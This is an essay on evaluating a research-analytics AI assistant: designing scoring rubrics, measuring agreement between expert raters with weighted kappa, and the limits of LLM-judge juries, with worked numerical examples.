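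Two fractions would be more informative than one level. The first is the share of claims that follow from the retrieved data, and the second is the share that an independent query confirms. If 19 of 20 figures match the retrieved data but an independent query confirms only 12, the fault lies in retrieval, not writing. Evaluators need database access to run these queries. *DREAM* (2026), a framework for evaluating research agents, argues that existing methods neglect factual correctness because their evaluators can't retrieve evidence themselves. Confirming every figure in 168 answers would take a long time, but a sample would be enough. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' citation exercise chose five to eight central claims per report.

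Deciding how strictly to treat inferences is harder. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested a ten-item checklist on answers that human annotators had judged faithful to their sources. One item prohibited conclusions that went beyond what a source directly supported. Depending on the run, 21 or 22 of 40 faithful answers failed this item, because combining several passages into an answer requires light inference.

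Analytics answers also need inference. Publication and citation counts may show that Cambridge publishes less than Tokyo but receives more citations per paper, even if no database record states this. The same counts would not show that Cambridge's papers are cited more because its laboratories are better funded. A rubric item could accept conclusions that follow from arithmetic or direct comparison and require separate evidence for causal claims.

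### Scoring the sustainable energy answer

AnalyticsGPT's answer about the school's sustainable energy day lists its figures for the five UN goals before repeating them in the table. It gives two or so recent works for each "notable author" and closes with a general paragraph about inspiring the audience. A strict and a lenient rater could both defend their scores from the rubric:

| Criterion | Strict | Lenient | What they disagree about |
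|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3 | 5 | Whether titles without explanations count as contributions, and whether the goal statistics are a bonus |
| Coherence | 3 | 4 | Whether repeating the figures in a table is a misuse of tables |
| Verifiability | 4 | 4 | Nothing: works and goals have links, but the authors' totals don't |
| Claim validity | 3 | 5 | Whether words such as "notable" and "impactful" are claims |

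The strict scores average 3.25 and the lenient ones 4.5. Neither rater has misread the answer.

The answer calls four authors "notable", which a teacher would take to mean that other researchers regard their work as important. The answer's own figures suggest otherwise. The world average for field-weighted citation impact is 1. The first two authors average 0.43 and 0.38, and the other two average 1.08, which is slightly above the norm. The authors appear in descending order of total citations, so the system may have chosen them by volume. An author with 152 papers on energy is notable in that sense.

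A rater is most likely to catch this under claim validity, because "notable" is an interpretation that the data contradict. But the rater has to treat the word as a claim and know that 1 is the world average, which the answer never mentions. A rater might also catch it under coverage if they think the "most relevant" contributions have to be influential. They would not catch it under coherence, because the section is tidy, or under verifiability, because the figures could be traceable. There is a plainer error in the introduction. According to it, the answer will highlight key institutions, but the answer names none.

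A rubric written for this question could catch the problem directly. Here are four invented items, with weights in the style of Sharma and colleagues:

| Item | Weight | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Names specific works on sustainable energy | 5 | Yes |
| Explains what each work found | 5 | No |
| Explains why the works suit a school audience | 3 | No |
| Calls an author notable without saying that their citation impact is below average | −4 | Yes |

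Sharma and colleagues calculate the score by dividing the total weight of the items that apply by the total of the positive weights. Here it is (5 − 4) / (5 + 5 + 3) = 1/13, or about 8%. Without the negative item it would be 5/13, or about 38%. The score depends heavily on the weights, and someone who thinks 8% is too harsh can say which weight should change, which is harder to do with a coverage score of 3.

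### Levels or yes/no items

Raters usually agree more when they have fewer options. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between LLM judges and experts on a scale from 0 to 1. With two options, satisfied or not, agreement was between 0.72 and 0.76. Adding "partially satisfied" reduced it to between 0.53 and 0.57. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, found a similar drop in a model's accuracy when grading school science answers, from 76% with two labels to 57% with five.

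Some of that drop occurs because guessing right is harder with five options than with two. Deng and colleagues also report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and it fell from 0.51 to 0.34. But their five labels were categories such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant", not steps on a scale, where a 4 in place of a 5 would be a small error.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a framework for scoring with rubrics and reports a test of an LLM judge on 100 chatbot conversations. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes/no item about factual accuracy. On four rating scales, it matched exactly only 38–58% of the time but was within one step 85–93% of the time. Its ratings on the scales still ranked the conversations fairly well, and a scale carries more information than a yes/no item when quality varies by degree.

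A longer scale is unlikely to help. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales, including 0–5 and 0–100, and found that models agreed best with people on 0–5.

The content of a rubric can matter much more than its format. Asgari and colleagues had models grade security reports, some correct and some with planted flaws, using six hand-written checks presented as a yes/no list, a paragraph or a set of 1–5 ratings. In all three formats, the models passed 96–98% of the correct reports and caught every flaw. With twelve checks written by a language model, they passed only 4–8% of the correct reports in the same formats, mostly because the checks required things that the task didn't, such as advice on fixing the problem.

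These reports had to pass every check, so a longer list is more likely to fail good answers. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good answers, and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of them will pass, even though each check would look reasonable on its own. Scoring the share of checks passed is more forgiving, and an evaluator can reserve the all-or-nothing rule for a few mandatory checks.

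### One rubric or many sub-criteria

A related choice is whether to give raters one rubric for the whole judgement or break it into parts. The strongest case for one rubric is *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, which compared five ways of grading with language models on four sets of expert-scored answers. The paper concludes that a single rubric in a single prompt should be the default.

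Their main result, that it reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, is little evidence about rubric design, because the baselines were different, mostly weaker models that used the same single-rubric format. The useful comparison is between formats within one model. The table gives the average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale, for two of the five models. The first two rows compare the single rubric with a version split into weighted sub-criteria, and the last two compare it with a list of items scored one at a time.

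| Task | Alternative format | GPT-4.1: single / alternative | Claude 3.5 Haiku: single / alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | Sub-criteria | 13.4 / 13.6 | 13.6 / 18.0 |
| Harmful responses | Sub-criteria | 9.8 / 23.5 | 13.3 / 38.7 |
| Biology questions | Item list | 12.0 / 14.4 | 26.3 / 15.5 |
| DNA-ordering tasks | Item list | 3.8 / 8.6 | 6.0 / 8.1 |

Sub-criteria did badly, especially on harmful responses. But a language model had divided the original rubrics into sub-criteria, and an algorithm had set the weights using 85 synthetic examples. Dev and colleagues think the method overfitted to those examples. The essays also favoured the single rubric because experts had used it to give each essay one overall score, so a judge using it followed the same procedure that had produced the expert scores.

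The item lists are closer to what an expert would write for a research-analytics question. Each biology question had its own list of 1 to 22 items, and these lists reduced error for the three smaller models but slightly increased it for the two larger ones. On the DNA-ordering tasks, the single rubric was better for all five models. The RAND results are good evidence against having a model split up a rubric, but weaker evidence against itemised lists that experts write.

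The evidence for question-specific rubrics also has gaps. Sharma and colleagues show that models can apply expert-written items about as experts do, but they don't score the same answers with a single rubric for comparison. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, compared scores on abstract dimensions with a fixed checklist for each question, and found that the checklists raised the correlation between LLM judges from 0.35 to 0.82. It did not test whether the judges also came closer to human experts, and judges can agree with one another but still be wrong.

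Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, expected separate criteria to bring models' scores closer to people's, but the results were mixed. Representative examples and added context improved agreement, while more complex rubrics tended to reduce it. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), the best model's agreement with human raters was only 0.32 when it scored six dimensions at once. Detailed guidelines helped when models gave one overall score, but short keyword descriptions usually worked better when they gave several.

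These studies suggest that items should be few, short and written by someone who knows the subject. They don't support a general preference for one rubric or many criteria. For a research-analytics assistant, items are most useful for facts a rater can check, such as whether a required point is present, a link works or a figure matches the database. Readability and overall helpfulness are better suited to a scale.

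Having a language model revise a finished rubric is risky. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their items with extra wording and examples, agreement with experts fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Short examples within the original items raised agreement by one to three points. When Asgari and colleagues asked models to review a hand-written rubric for gaps, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% because the models kept adding requirements.

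A small pilot can expose most of these problems. The evaluator writes a few answers that experts agree are good, then makes copies with one planted flaw each, such as a missing institution, a figure from the wrong year, an invented link, or a below-average author described as notable. The good answers should score well, and each flaw should lower the score on the criterion designed to catch it while changing the other scores little. Asgari and colleagues recommend reporting the results for good and flawed answers separately, because a rubric that fails nearly everything will look accurate if nearly all the test answers are flawed. One of their rubrics passed only 5.6% of correct reports but would still have been 89% accurate on a set in which 90% of reports had flaws.

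### High scores and hidden trade-offs

The baseline's high scores left AnalyticsGPT little room to do better, a problem known as a ceiling effect. AnalyticsGPT's mean coherence score was 4.59. If raters gave only whole numbers, at least 59% of its scores must have been 5s, because a smaller share would give a lower mean even if every other score were a 4. By the same reasoning, at least 38% of the baseline's coherence scores were 5s, which AnalyticsGPT could match but not beat.

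A ceiling can therefore shrink a real gap, and it makes the result depend on how freely raters award the top score. Asgari and colleagues had three models rate the same reports on the same general 1–5 scale, and counted a correct report as passing only if it got a 5. The three models passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of the correct reports.

Harder questions would help, and so would a top level with a specific requirement instead of "above and beyond". Countable measures tend to leave more room below the maximum score. The best agent Sharma and colleagues tested met 67.7% of the weighted criteria, and no system in Patel and colleagues' benchmark exceeded 31% across all their measures. Low scores don't prove that a rubric is better, though, because unnecessary requirements would also lower them. The pilot's good answers can be used to check for such requirements. A report should give the share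 of answers at each level as well as the mean.

Ly and colleagues also average the four criteria into one figure, 4.45 for AnalyticsGPT and 4.17 for the baseline. An average of this kind treats a point of coherence as a fair exchange for a point of claim validity. Consider two invented systems:

| System | Coverage | Coherence | Verifiability | Claim validity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
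| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.25 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |

System A writes thorough, polished and well-referenced answers that misinterpret the data. For a research office deciding where money goes, it is a worse choice than System B. Patel and colleagues combine their measures with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so one low score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. This gives 3.98 for A and 4.23 for B, which is the right order but a small difference for such a serious fault.

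No formula can settle the weights, because users want different things. When Hwang and colleagues compared experts' overall preferences with their scores on each criterion, one expert's preferences mostly followed relevance and recall, while another gave much more weight to citation recall. Sharma and colleagues found a trade-off within a single criterion. Gemini's research agent produced 111 citations with 81% accuracy (roughly 90 accurate and 21 inaccurate), while Perplexity's produced 31 with 90% accuracy (roughly 28 accurate and 3 inaccurate). Someone starting a literature search might prefer Gemini's answer, but someone about to send a report to a university's governing board would probably prefer Perplexity's.

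It is safer to publish the four scores separately and set a minimum for any criterion on which failure would make an answer unusable. For example, if the minimum for claim validity were 4, the evaluator would report the share of each system's answers that scored at least 4, and system A's polished writing could not make up for its misreadings.

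## Having subject-matter experts score the answers

In the AnalyticsGPT evaluation, two experts applied the rubric to all 168 answers, and their measured agreement was lower for the tool's answers than for the baseline's. The experts may really have disagreed more about the tool's answers, which were better, or the lower figure may be a side effect of the statistic Ly and colleagues used. The published numbers make the second explanation more likely but don't prove it.

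### From recruitment to a final score

Expert scoring has five steps:

1. **Recruit.** Two experts are the minimum. Three are better, because when two disagree nobody can tell which of them is unusual.
2. **Train.** The experts score ten or twenty answers from outside the test set, including some bad ones. They compare scores, discuss the differences and write what they decide into the rubric.
3. **Score independently.** Each expert scores every answer from both systems, in random order, without seeing anyone else's scores.
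4. **Measure agreement.** The evaluator uses the original scores, before any discussion, and keeps the criteria and the systems separate.
5. **Average or adjudicate.** The evaluator takes the mean, or the experts discuss large differences and settle on one score.

Each expert should score both systems because experts differ in severity, the general tendency to score low. If one expert gives half a point less than the other on everything, both systems' scores fall by the same amount and the gap between them doesn't change. If one expert scored only the tool and the other only the baseline, the difference in severity would shift the gap by half a point.

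Teams often skip training because expert time is expensive. Even at ten minutes an answer, 168 answers take each expert 28 hours. But without training, experts may agree less often. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts rated 75 add-on skills for medical research agents and gave the same rank to only 37.3% of them. The paper links the poor agreement partly to the lack of shared examples beforehand. Ly and colleagues don't describe a training round or say how they settled disagreements. Their experts came from the same team, which may have given them some common habits.

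### Weighted kappa and the problem of high scores

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers to which both experts gave the same score. It treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5, and it gives credit for matches that would happen by luck. Weighted kappa deals with both problems. Ly and colleagues use the quadratic version, in which the penalty is the square of the difference, so being two points apart counts four times as much as being one point apart:

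κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers to which the first expert gave score i and the second gave score j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if their scores were unrelated. It equals the number of answers to which the first expert gave i, multiplied by the number to which the second gave j, divided by the total number of answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

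Suppose two experts score 20 good answers, and each gives twelve 5s and eight 4s:

| First expert | Second expert | Answers | Expected by chance | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 0 |

The observed penalty is 4 + 4 = 8 and the expected penalty is 4.8 + 4.8 = 9.6, so kappa is 1 − 8/9.6, or about 0.17. That looks very low, given that the two raters' scores never differed by more than a point.

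Now suppose they score 20 answers of very mixed quality, and each uses every score from 1 to 5 four times. Again they give the same score to 12 answers and differ by one point on the other 8.

| Measure | Mixed answers (1 to 5) | Good answers (4 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 60% | 60% |
| Within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Average squared difference | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average squared difference expected by chance | 4.00 | 0.48 |
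| Weighted kappa | 0.90 | 0.17 |

The experts' scores differ by exactly the same amount in both cases. Kappa falls sharply when both experts use only 4s and 5s because it compares their disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, which is small when the scores span such a narrow range.

*An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement* (2019) points out that kappa can be low even when raters agree very well, if their ratings fall on one or two high levels of the scale. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes the same problem in grant review. Reviewers may agree well enough across all proposals, but an analysis restricted to proposals of similar quality often estimates their reliability at zero.

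The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from the raters' severity or random error. It has the same problem because, as *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* explains, the same amount of error matters more when the things being rated are alike. With two raters, it is usually close to quadratic-weighted kappa. Its advantages are that it handles any number of raters and has separate versions for one rater's score and for the average of several.

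Plain agreement doesn't shrink as the range of scores narrows, but it can overstate how well experts agree. In the set of good answers, two experts assigning their 4s and 5s at random would still match 52% of the time, so 60% agreement is not much better than chance. It is best to report plain agreement with kappa or the intraclass correlation, and to include each expert's mean score. *Exposía* (2026), a study of the assessment of academic writing, uses the difference in means to explain some agreement figures near or below zero. On one criterion, one group of raters scored about 0.3 points lower than the other, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

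### Agreement between the AnalyticsGPT experts

The experts' weighted kappa was between 0.141 and 0.342 on the tool's answers and between 0.462 and 0.543 on the baseline's. Ly and colleagues call this fair to moderate agreement, which slightly overstates the agreement at 0.141. The last column of the table roughly estimates what kappa would have been on the tool's answers if the spread of scores had narrowed but the experts had still differed by as much as they did on the baseline's.

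| Criterion | Baseline | AnalyticsGPT | AnalyticsGPT, predicted from narrower spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.462 | 0.215 | 0.24 |
| Coherence | 0.543 | 0.209 | −0.05 |
| Verifiability | 0.482 | 0.342 | −0.08 |
| Claim validity | 0.465 | 0.141 | −0.26 |

For coverage, the ratio of the squared published spreads is 0.95²/1.13² = 0.71. Dividing the baseline's shortfall from perfect agreement (1 − 0.462 = 0.538) by this ratio gives 0.76, so the predicted kappa is 0.24. The observed kappa is close to the prediction for coverage and well above it for the other three criteria. The narrower range of scores is therefore more than enough to account for the drop, and the experts may even have agreed more closely on the tool's answers than on the baseline's. The calculation is rough because the published spreads include the LLM jury's scores, and the experts' own scores may have been spread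 differently.

A few obvious failures can raise kappa considerably. If we add one answer that both experts score 1 to the invented set of 20 good answers, kappa rises from 0.17 to 0.77. The baseline had five critical retrieval errors and AnalyticsGPT had one, and experts can easily agree on how to score an answer without data. Rao and Callison-Burch saw a similar pattern when two LLM judges marked research reports against yes/no items. Kappa was 0.654 for the clearly weakest system and 0.398 for the top-ranked one.

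The two experts may still have genuinely disagreed, because the rubric's top levels are its vaguest and AnalyticsGPT's answers would have reached them more often. For example, one expert may count an unrequested table of co-authors as "above and beyond" coverage while the other considers it padding.

Tables of the two experts' scores against each other, one for each criterion and system, would distinguish between these explanations. If the average difference between the experts is about the same for both systems, the narrower range is the explanation. If it is larger for the tool, the experts disagreed more about its answers. Ly and colleagues don't publish these tables, though they could produce them without new scoring.

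Whatever the cause, scores with a kappa of 0.2 are a poor guide to which of the tool's answers are better, so a developer can't rely on them to find the ten worst answers to repair. They are more reliable for comparing the two systems overall, because random errors on individual answers partly cancel out over 84 questions.

### What averaging two experts buys

Averaging also cancels some of the error in the score of a single answer. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If r is the reliability of one rater's scores, the average of k raters has a reliability of

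kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With two raters and r = 0.2, this is 0.4/1.2, or 0.33. With r = 0.5, it is 1/1.5, or 0.67.

| Raters averaged | One rater's reliability 0.2 | One rater's reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

If one expert's scores have a reliability of 0.5, averaging the scores of four experts raises it to 0.8, a common target. If one expert's reliability is 0.2, reaching 0.8 takes sixteen experts, and the money would be better spent on a clearer rubric or a more varied set of answers. If kappa is treated as an estimate of one expert's reliability, averaging the scores of the two AnalyticsGPT experts gives a reliability between 0.25 and 0.51 for the tool's answers and between 0.63 and 0.70 for the baseline's.

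Published reliability figures may be for a single rater or for the average of several raters, and the figure for the average is always higher. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reports both for three raters of Korean essays. On organisation, reliability was 0.62 for one rater and 0.83 for the mean of all three.

The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If both experts are impressed by length, averaging their scores leaves that bias untouched.

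### Near-experts and deep experts

Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI examined what kind of experts to recruit and what to ask them. Through a freelancing site, they hired four people with computer science expertise and one mathematician, and had them judge reports on computer science questions in three settings.

In the main setting, two experts ranked each set of three reports on the same question by overall preference, with ties allowed. The 200 questions produced 600 pairs of reports, and the experts agreed on 55.0% of them. Each pair had three possible results (either report wins, or they tie), so the experts would agree by chance about a third of the time if the results were equally common.

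Many of the disagreements were between a tie and a narrow preference. Hwang and colleagues say that giving these cases half credit raises agreement to 82.9%, but it would raise agreement only from 55% to 77.5% even if every disagreement involved a tie. Full credit would fit the 82.9% figure, and would mean that the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

The other two settings varied the depth of expertise. Near-experts judged reports on existing questions within or near their field. Deep experts wrote five questions each and judged the reports on those questions. They were told to choose a topic they knew intimately, ideally one related to their own research. In both settings the experts also rated the reports on each criterion, which took about 90 minutes for three reports. Hwang and colleagues then compared the experts' judgements with an LLM judge's.

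| Experts' judgement compared with the LLM judge's | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Average of the four criteria | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Answer relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge is a better substitute for a near-expert than for a deep expert. The overall figures and citation recall support this, as does a rank correlation that was higher for near-experts on all four criteria. But the percentages for relevance were higher for deep experts. With only 60 pairs for near-experts and 75 for deep experts, a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance. The two groups also judged different questions, and one of the research systems changed between the settings.

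A follow-up exercise fits their conclusion better. The experts reviewed 151 cases in which the LLM judge had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant. Near-experts switched to the judge's answer more often, while deep experts tended to call the difference subjective. The two groups were about equally likely to keep their own answer as the only right one, doing so in 15–17% of cases.

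For research analytics, a near-expert might be a bibliometrics specialist who knows what a field-weighted citation impact of 0.43 means. A deep expert might be an analyst in Tokyo's research office who would notice that an answer left out half the physics department. Ly and colleagues' experts knew the products around AnalyticsGPT, but the questions covered many fields and institutions, so they were probably near-experts for most of them. Near-experts are adequate for scoring coherence and verifiability. A team that cares about subtle omissions should also have some experts write questions about their own institutions and score the answers.

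Hwang and colleagues' experts weighted the criteria differently, so an overall preference is a bad test of any single criterion. The LLM judge's recall scores matched near-experts' overall preferences only 25.0% of the time, but matched their ratings of recall itself 58.3% of the time. Ly and colleagues avoided this problem by having their experts score each criterion.

Agreement also depended on which systems the experts were comparing:

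| Systems compared | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| One strong and one weak | 73.1% |
| One strong, one middling and one weak | 64.1% |
| The two best | 55.3% |
| All six | 55.0% |

The same experts can look reliable or unreliable depending on how hard their task is. A team could therefore raise its agreement figure by choosing a terrible baseline, which would make the experts' task easier.

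### Agreement in other studies

Other studies of expert-scored reports have mostly found higher agreement than 55%, though they measure it differently.

- Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, had two experts in the relevant subject score each of 45 research reports. The correlation between their scores was 0.81, and they ordered pairs of reports the same way 79% of the time.
- Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, gave 4,052 yes/no judgements about financial reports to three analysts with about ten years' experience each. Any two of them agreed 81% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.62.
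- Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, had five experts compare each of ten pairs of machine-written research reports. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The analysts checked specific yes/no items, while Artiles and colleagues' experts decided which of two reports was better. The difference in agreement is about what one would expect from such different tasks, although the reports and the experts also differed. An evaluator setting a target for agreement in a new study should base it on an earlier study with a similar task and a similar range of quality. A kappa of 0.6 on yes/no items is a poor guide to what to expect on a five-point coverage scale.

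### When disagreement is an error

*Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) notes that low agreement can come from careless scoring, an unclear criterion or raters who hold different views. Averaging the scores is a good response to random slips but can be a bad response to the other two causes.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, traced disagreement among examiners to one question. Three qualified examiners independently scored the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions, using the same official grading rules and model answers. Their agreement was only 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows more than two raters. Alpha was 0.75 on the ten answers to two of the questions and −0.34 on the five answers to the third.

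Three of those five answers reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The rules allow 0–1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7–8 for one with good reasoning, but don't specify how to score an answer with this omission. One examiner treated the omission as fatal and gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2. The other two treated it as a minor fault and gave scores between 6 and 8.

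The strict examiner averaged less than a point below the others on the remaining 12 answers, so general severity can't explain a gap of that size. The examiners all noticed the same omission but disagreed about how much it mattered, and the rules permit either reading. With only 15 answers, the exact figures are uncertain (the 95% interval for the 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71), but the scores clearly show the split.

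Averaging the scores hides this disagreement. One answer received 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3. The scoring rules define that as "acceptable" reasoning, but none of the three examiners rated it that way. Adding LLM judges wouldn't have recovered the strict view either. Of the 26 that Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested, 22 scored these answers in or near the majority's range, and none consistently matched the strict examiner.

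Akarajaradwong and colleagues deliberately gave the examiners no joint training. They wanted to measure the differences between examiners that affect a benchmark when it relies on a single qualified expert, and training would have removed them. Someone evaluating a tool usually wants to remove those differences, at least where the rubric simply leaves something unspecified. For example, the AnalyticsGPT rubric doesn't specify whether a list of titles counts as a set of "contributions" for a school's sustainable energy day. The experts can agree on a rule and rescore every affected answer from both systems.

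Some disagreements between experts remain however much the rubric is clarified. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a calibrated rubric to score 360 chatbot responses about mental health. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was between 0.09 and 0.30, and agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. More training would probably not have removed these differences, and the mean of their scores would not represent any of the three approaches.

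Research analytics has milder versions of the same conflict. A librarian may value an answer that lists everything, while a vice-chancellor wants three figures and a conclusion. The evaluator can usually find out what kind of disagreement it is by asking both experts to explain their scores:

| What the experts' explanations show | What to do |
|---|---|
| One of them missed something, such as a dead link | Correct the score, but calculate agreement from the originals |
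| One is slightly harsher about nearly everything | Average the scores and report both means |
| They read an unclear level of the rubric differently | Write a rule and rescore the affected answers from both systems |
| They want different things from an answer | Report the gap between the systems separately for each expert |

Asking experts only about their disagreements will miss the errors they share. Two experts unfamiliar with field-weighted citation impact could both accept the energy answer's "notable" authors and give it a 5 for claim validity, in perfect agreement. In the training round, having experts score the flawed answers from the rubric's pilot is an easy way to find such errors before the real scoring starts.

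## Having language models score the answers

An LLM judge can score the answers in minutes for very little money, while two experts would need about 56 hours between them. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, made 110,571 model calls for about $460, mostly to score student essays. At that price per call, scoring 168 answers on four criteria, three times each, would cost less than $10, though long answers with retrieved data attached would cost more.

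The saving is worthwhile only if the judge's scores reflect the same qualities as the experts' scores. The scores from AnalyticsGPT's jury mostly didn't, but judges in some other studies agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Agreement seems to depend largely on what the judge has to check and what it can check it against.

### What to put in the judge's prompt

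A judge's prompt normally contains the question, the answer and the rubric. That is enough to score coherence, but scoring the other three criteria requires more information.

| Criterion | What else the judge needs |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The required points, if the question doesn't make them obvious |
| Coherence | Nothing |
| Verifiability | The cited sources, and a way to open the links |
| Claim validity | The data that the system retrieved |

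A judge without the retrieved data can assess only whether a claim sounds plausible. A sentence crediting Tokyo with 12,400 physics papers reads the same whether the database returned 12,400 or 2,400. Ly and colleagues don't say whether their judges received the data. If they didn't, the jury's scores for claim validity can't have measured what the rubric describes.

When a claim depends on several sources, the judge should see them together. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that maps related concepts to guide its searches. The agent produced more effective citations per report with the map than without it (80 against 66), but its citation accuracy was lower (57.6% against 61.2%). They attribute the drop mainly to a scoring procedure that checks whether each citation supports its claim by itself. A sentence comparing the universities of Tokyo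 and Cambridge would fail that test if each university's figures came from a separate query.

Evaluators often tell the judge to reason step by step before giving a score, but this can make the judge less accurate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate when they answered directly and 69.2% accurate when they reasoned first.

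The wording of the rubric can also affect the scores. When Sunkavalli paraphrased a Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in almost the same order from most lenient to most severe, with a rank correlation of 0.89. For an English rubric, the correlation was only 0.56. An evaluator should therefore use practice answers to settle the wording and then keep it fixed, because a change halfway through could shift some judges' scores more than others'.

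### How AnalyticsGPT's jury voted

AnalyticsGPT's jury took the score with the highest average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Here is an invented example with four judges:

| Judge | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.80 |
| B | 4 | 0.85 |
| C | 4 | 0.75 |
| D | 5 | 0.95 |

The average confidence is 0.80 for a score of 4 and 0.95 for a score of 5, so the jury's score is 5. A majority vote or a median would have given 4, and a plain mean would have given 4.25.

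Letting one judge overrule three makes sense if confident judges are more often right. If the confidence ratings are just noise, the lone judge will still win about half the time, because one random number is about as likely to be above the average of three others as below it. It would be worse if judge D reported 0.95 confidence for everything, because its score would then win nearly every disagreement. If D were also the most lenient judge, the jury's scores would be lenient too.

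Ly and colleagues fall back on a majority vote only when the confidence ratings don't differ significantly, and they don't define "significantly". They also don't report whether the more confident scores were closer to the experts' scores. An evaluator can check this on answers that experts have also scored, by comparing the average error of high-confidence and low-confidence scores. If the errors are about the same, a mean or median is safer.

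### Why some of the jury's kappas were exactly zero

The weighted kappas between the jury and each expert ranged from −0.065 to 0.201:

| Criterion | AnalyticsGPT, first expert | AnalyticsGPT, second expert | Baseline, first expert | Baseline, second expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.180 | 0.076 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Coherence | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.049 | 0.014 |
| Verifiability | 0.201 | 0.084 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
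| Claim validity | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.065 | 0.020 |

On the baseline's answers, where the two experts agreed with each other at 0.46 or better, neither reached even 0.09 with the jury.

The four zeros probably mean that the jury gave all 84 AnalyticsGPT answers the same score for coherence, and did the same for claim validity. Ly and colleagues don't publish the jury's separate scores, so this is an inference from how kappa is calculated. If one rater gives every answer a 5, the observed pairs of scores are exactly the pairs expected by chance. The ratio of observed to expected penalties is then 1, and kappa is 1 minus that ratio, which is 0.

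Suppose an expert scores ten answers and gives three 5s, four 4s, two 3s and one 2. The table shows what happens when a jury gives all ten answers a 5, or gives nine of them a 5 and one a 4.

| Jury's scores | Observed penalty | Expected penalty | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for everything | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 4 for the answer the expert scored 2, and 5 for the rest | 16 | 19.8 | 0.19 |
| 4 for an answer the expert scored 5, and 5 for the rest | 22 | 19.8 | −0.11 |

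A jury that almost always gives the top score can therefore produce small positive and negative kappas like the ones in the AnalyticsGPT results.

The jury must have been the rater that gave every answer the same score. If either expert had done so, the kappa between the two experts would also have been zero, but it was 0.209 for coherence and 0.141 for claim validity. The jury was lenient, so its constant score was probably 5.

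Ly and colleagues attribute the low agreement to this leniency, which can't be the whole explanation. Quadratic-weighted kappa can also be written as

κ = 2c / (s₁² + s₂² + d²)

where c is the covariance of the two raters' scores (how far they rise and fall together), s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and d is the difference between their means. A jury that adds half a point to everything increases d, which brings kappa closer to zero. But kappa can only reach zero or go negative if c does. The jury was therefore not just a more generous version of the experts. On two criteria it apparently made no distinction at all between AnalyticsGPT's answers.

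The formula also shows that kappa can be low even when two raters' scores are moderately correlated, if one rater's scores barely vary. It would have helped to publish the mean and spread of the jury's scores and their correlation with each expert's scores.

### Severity in twelve judges

In a study from August 2026, Sunkavalli evaluated language models as an exam board would evaluate new markers. Twelve models each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli preregistered the main analyses, but the public copy of the plan went up after data collection, so the evidence for its date is Sunkavalli's own records.

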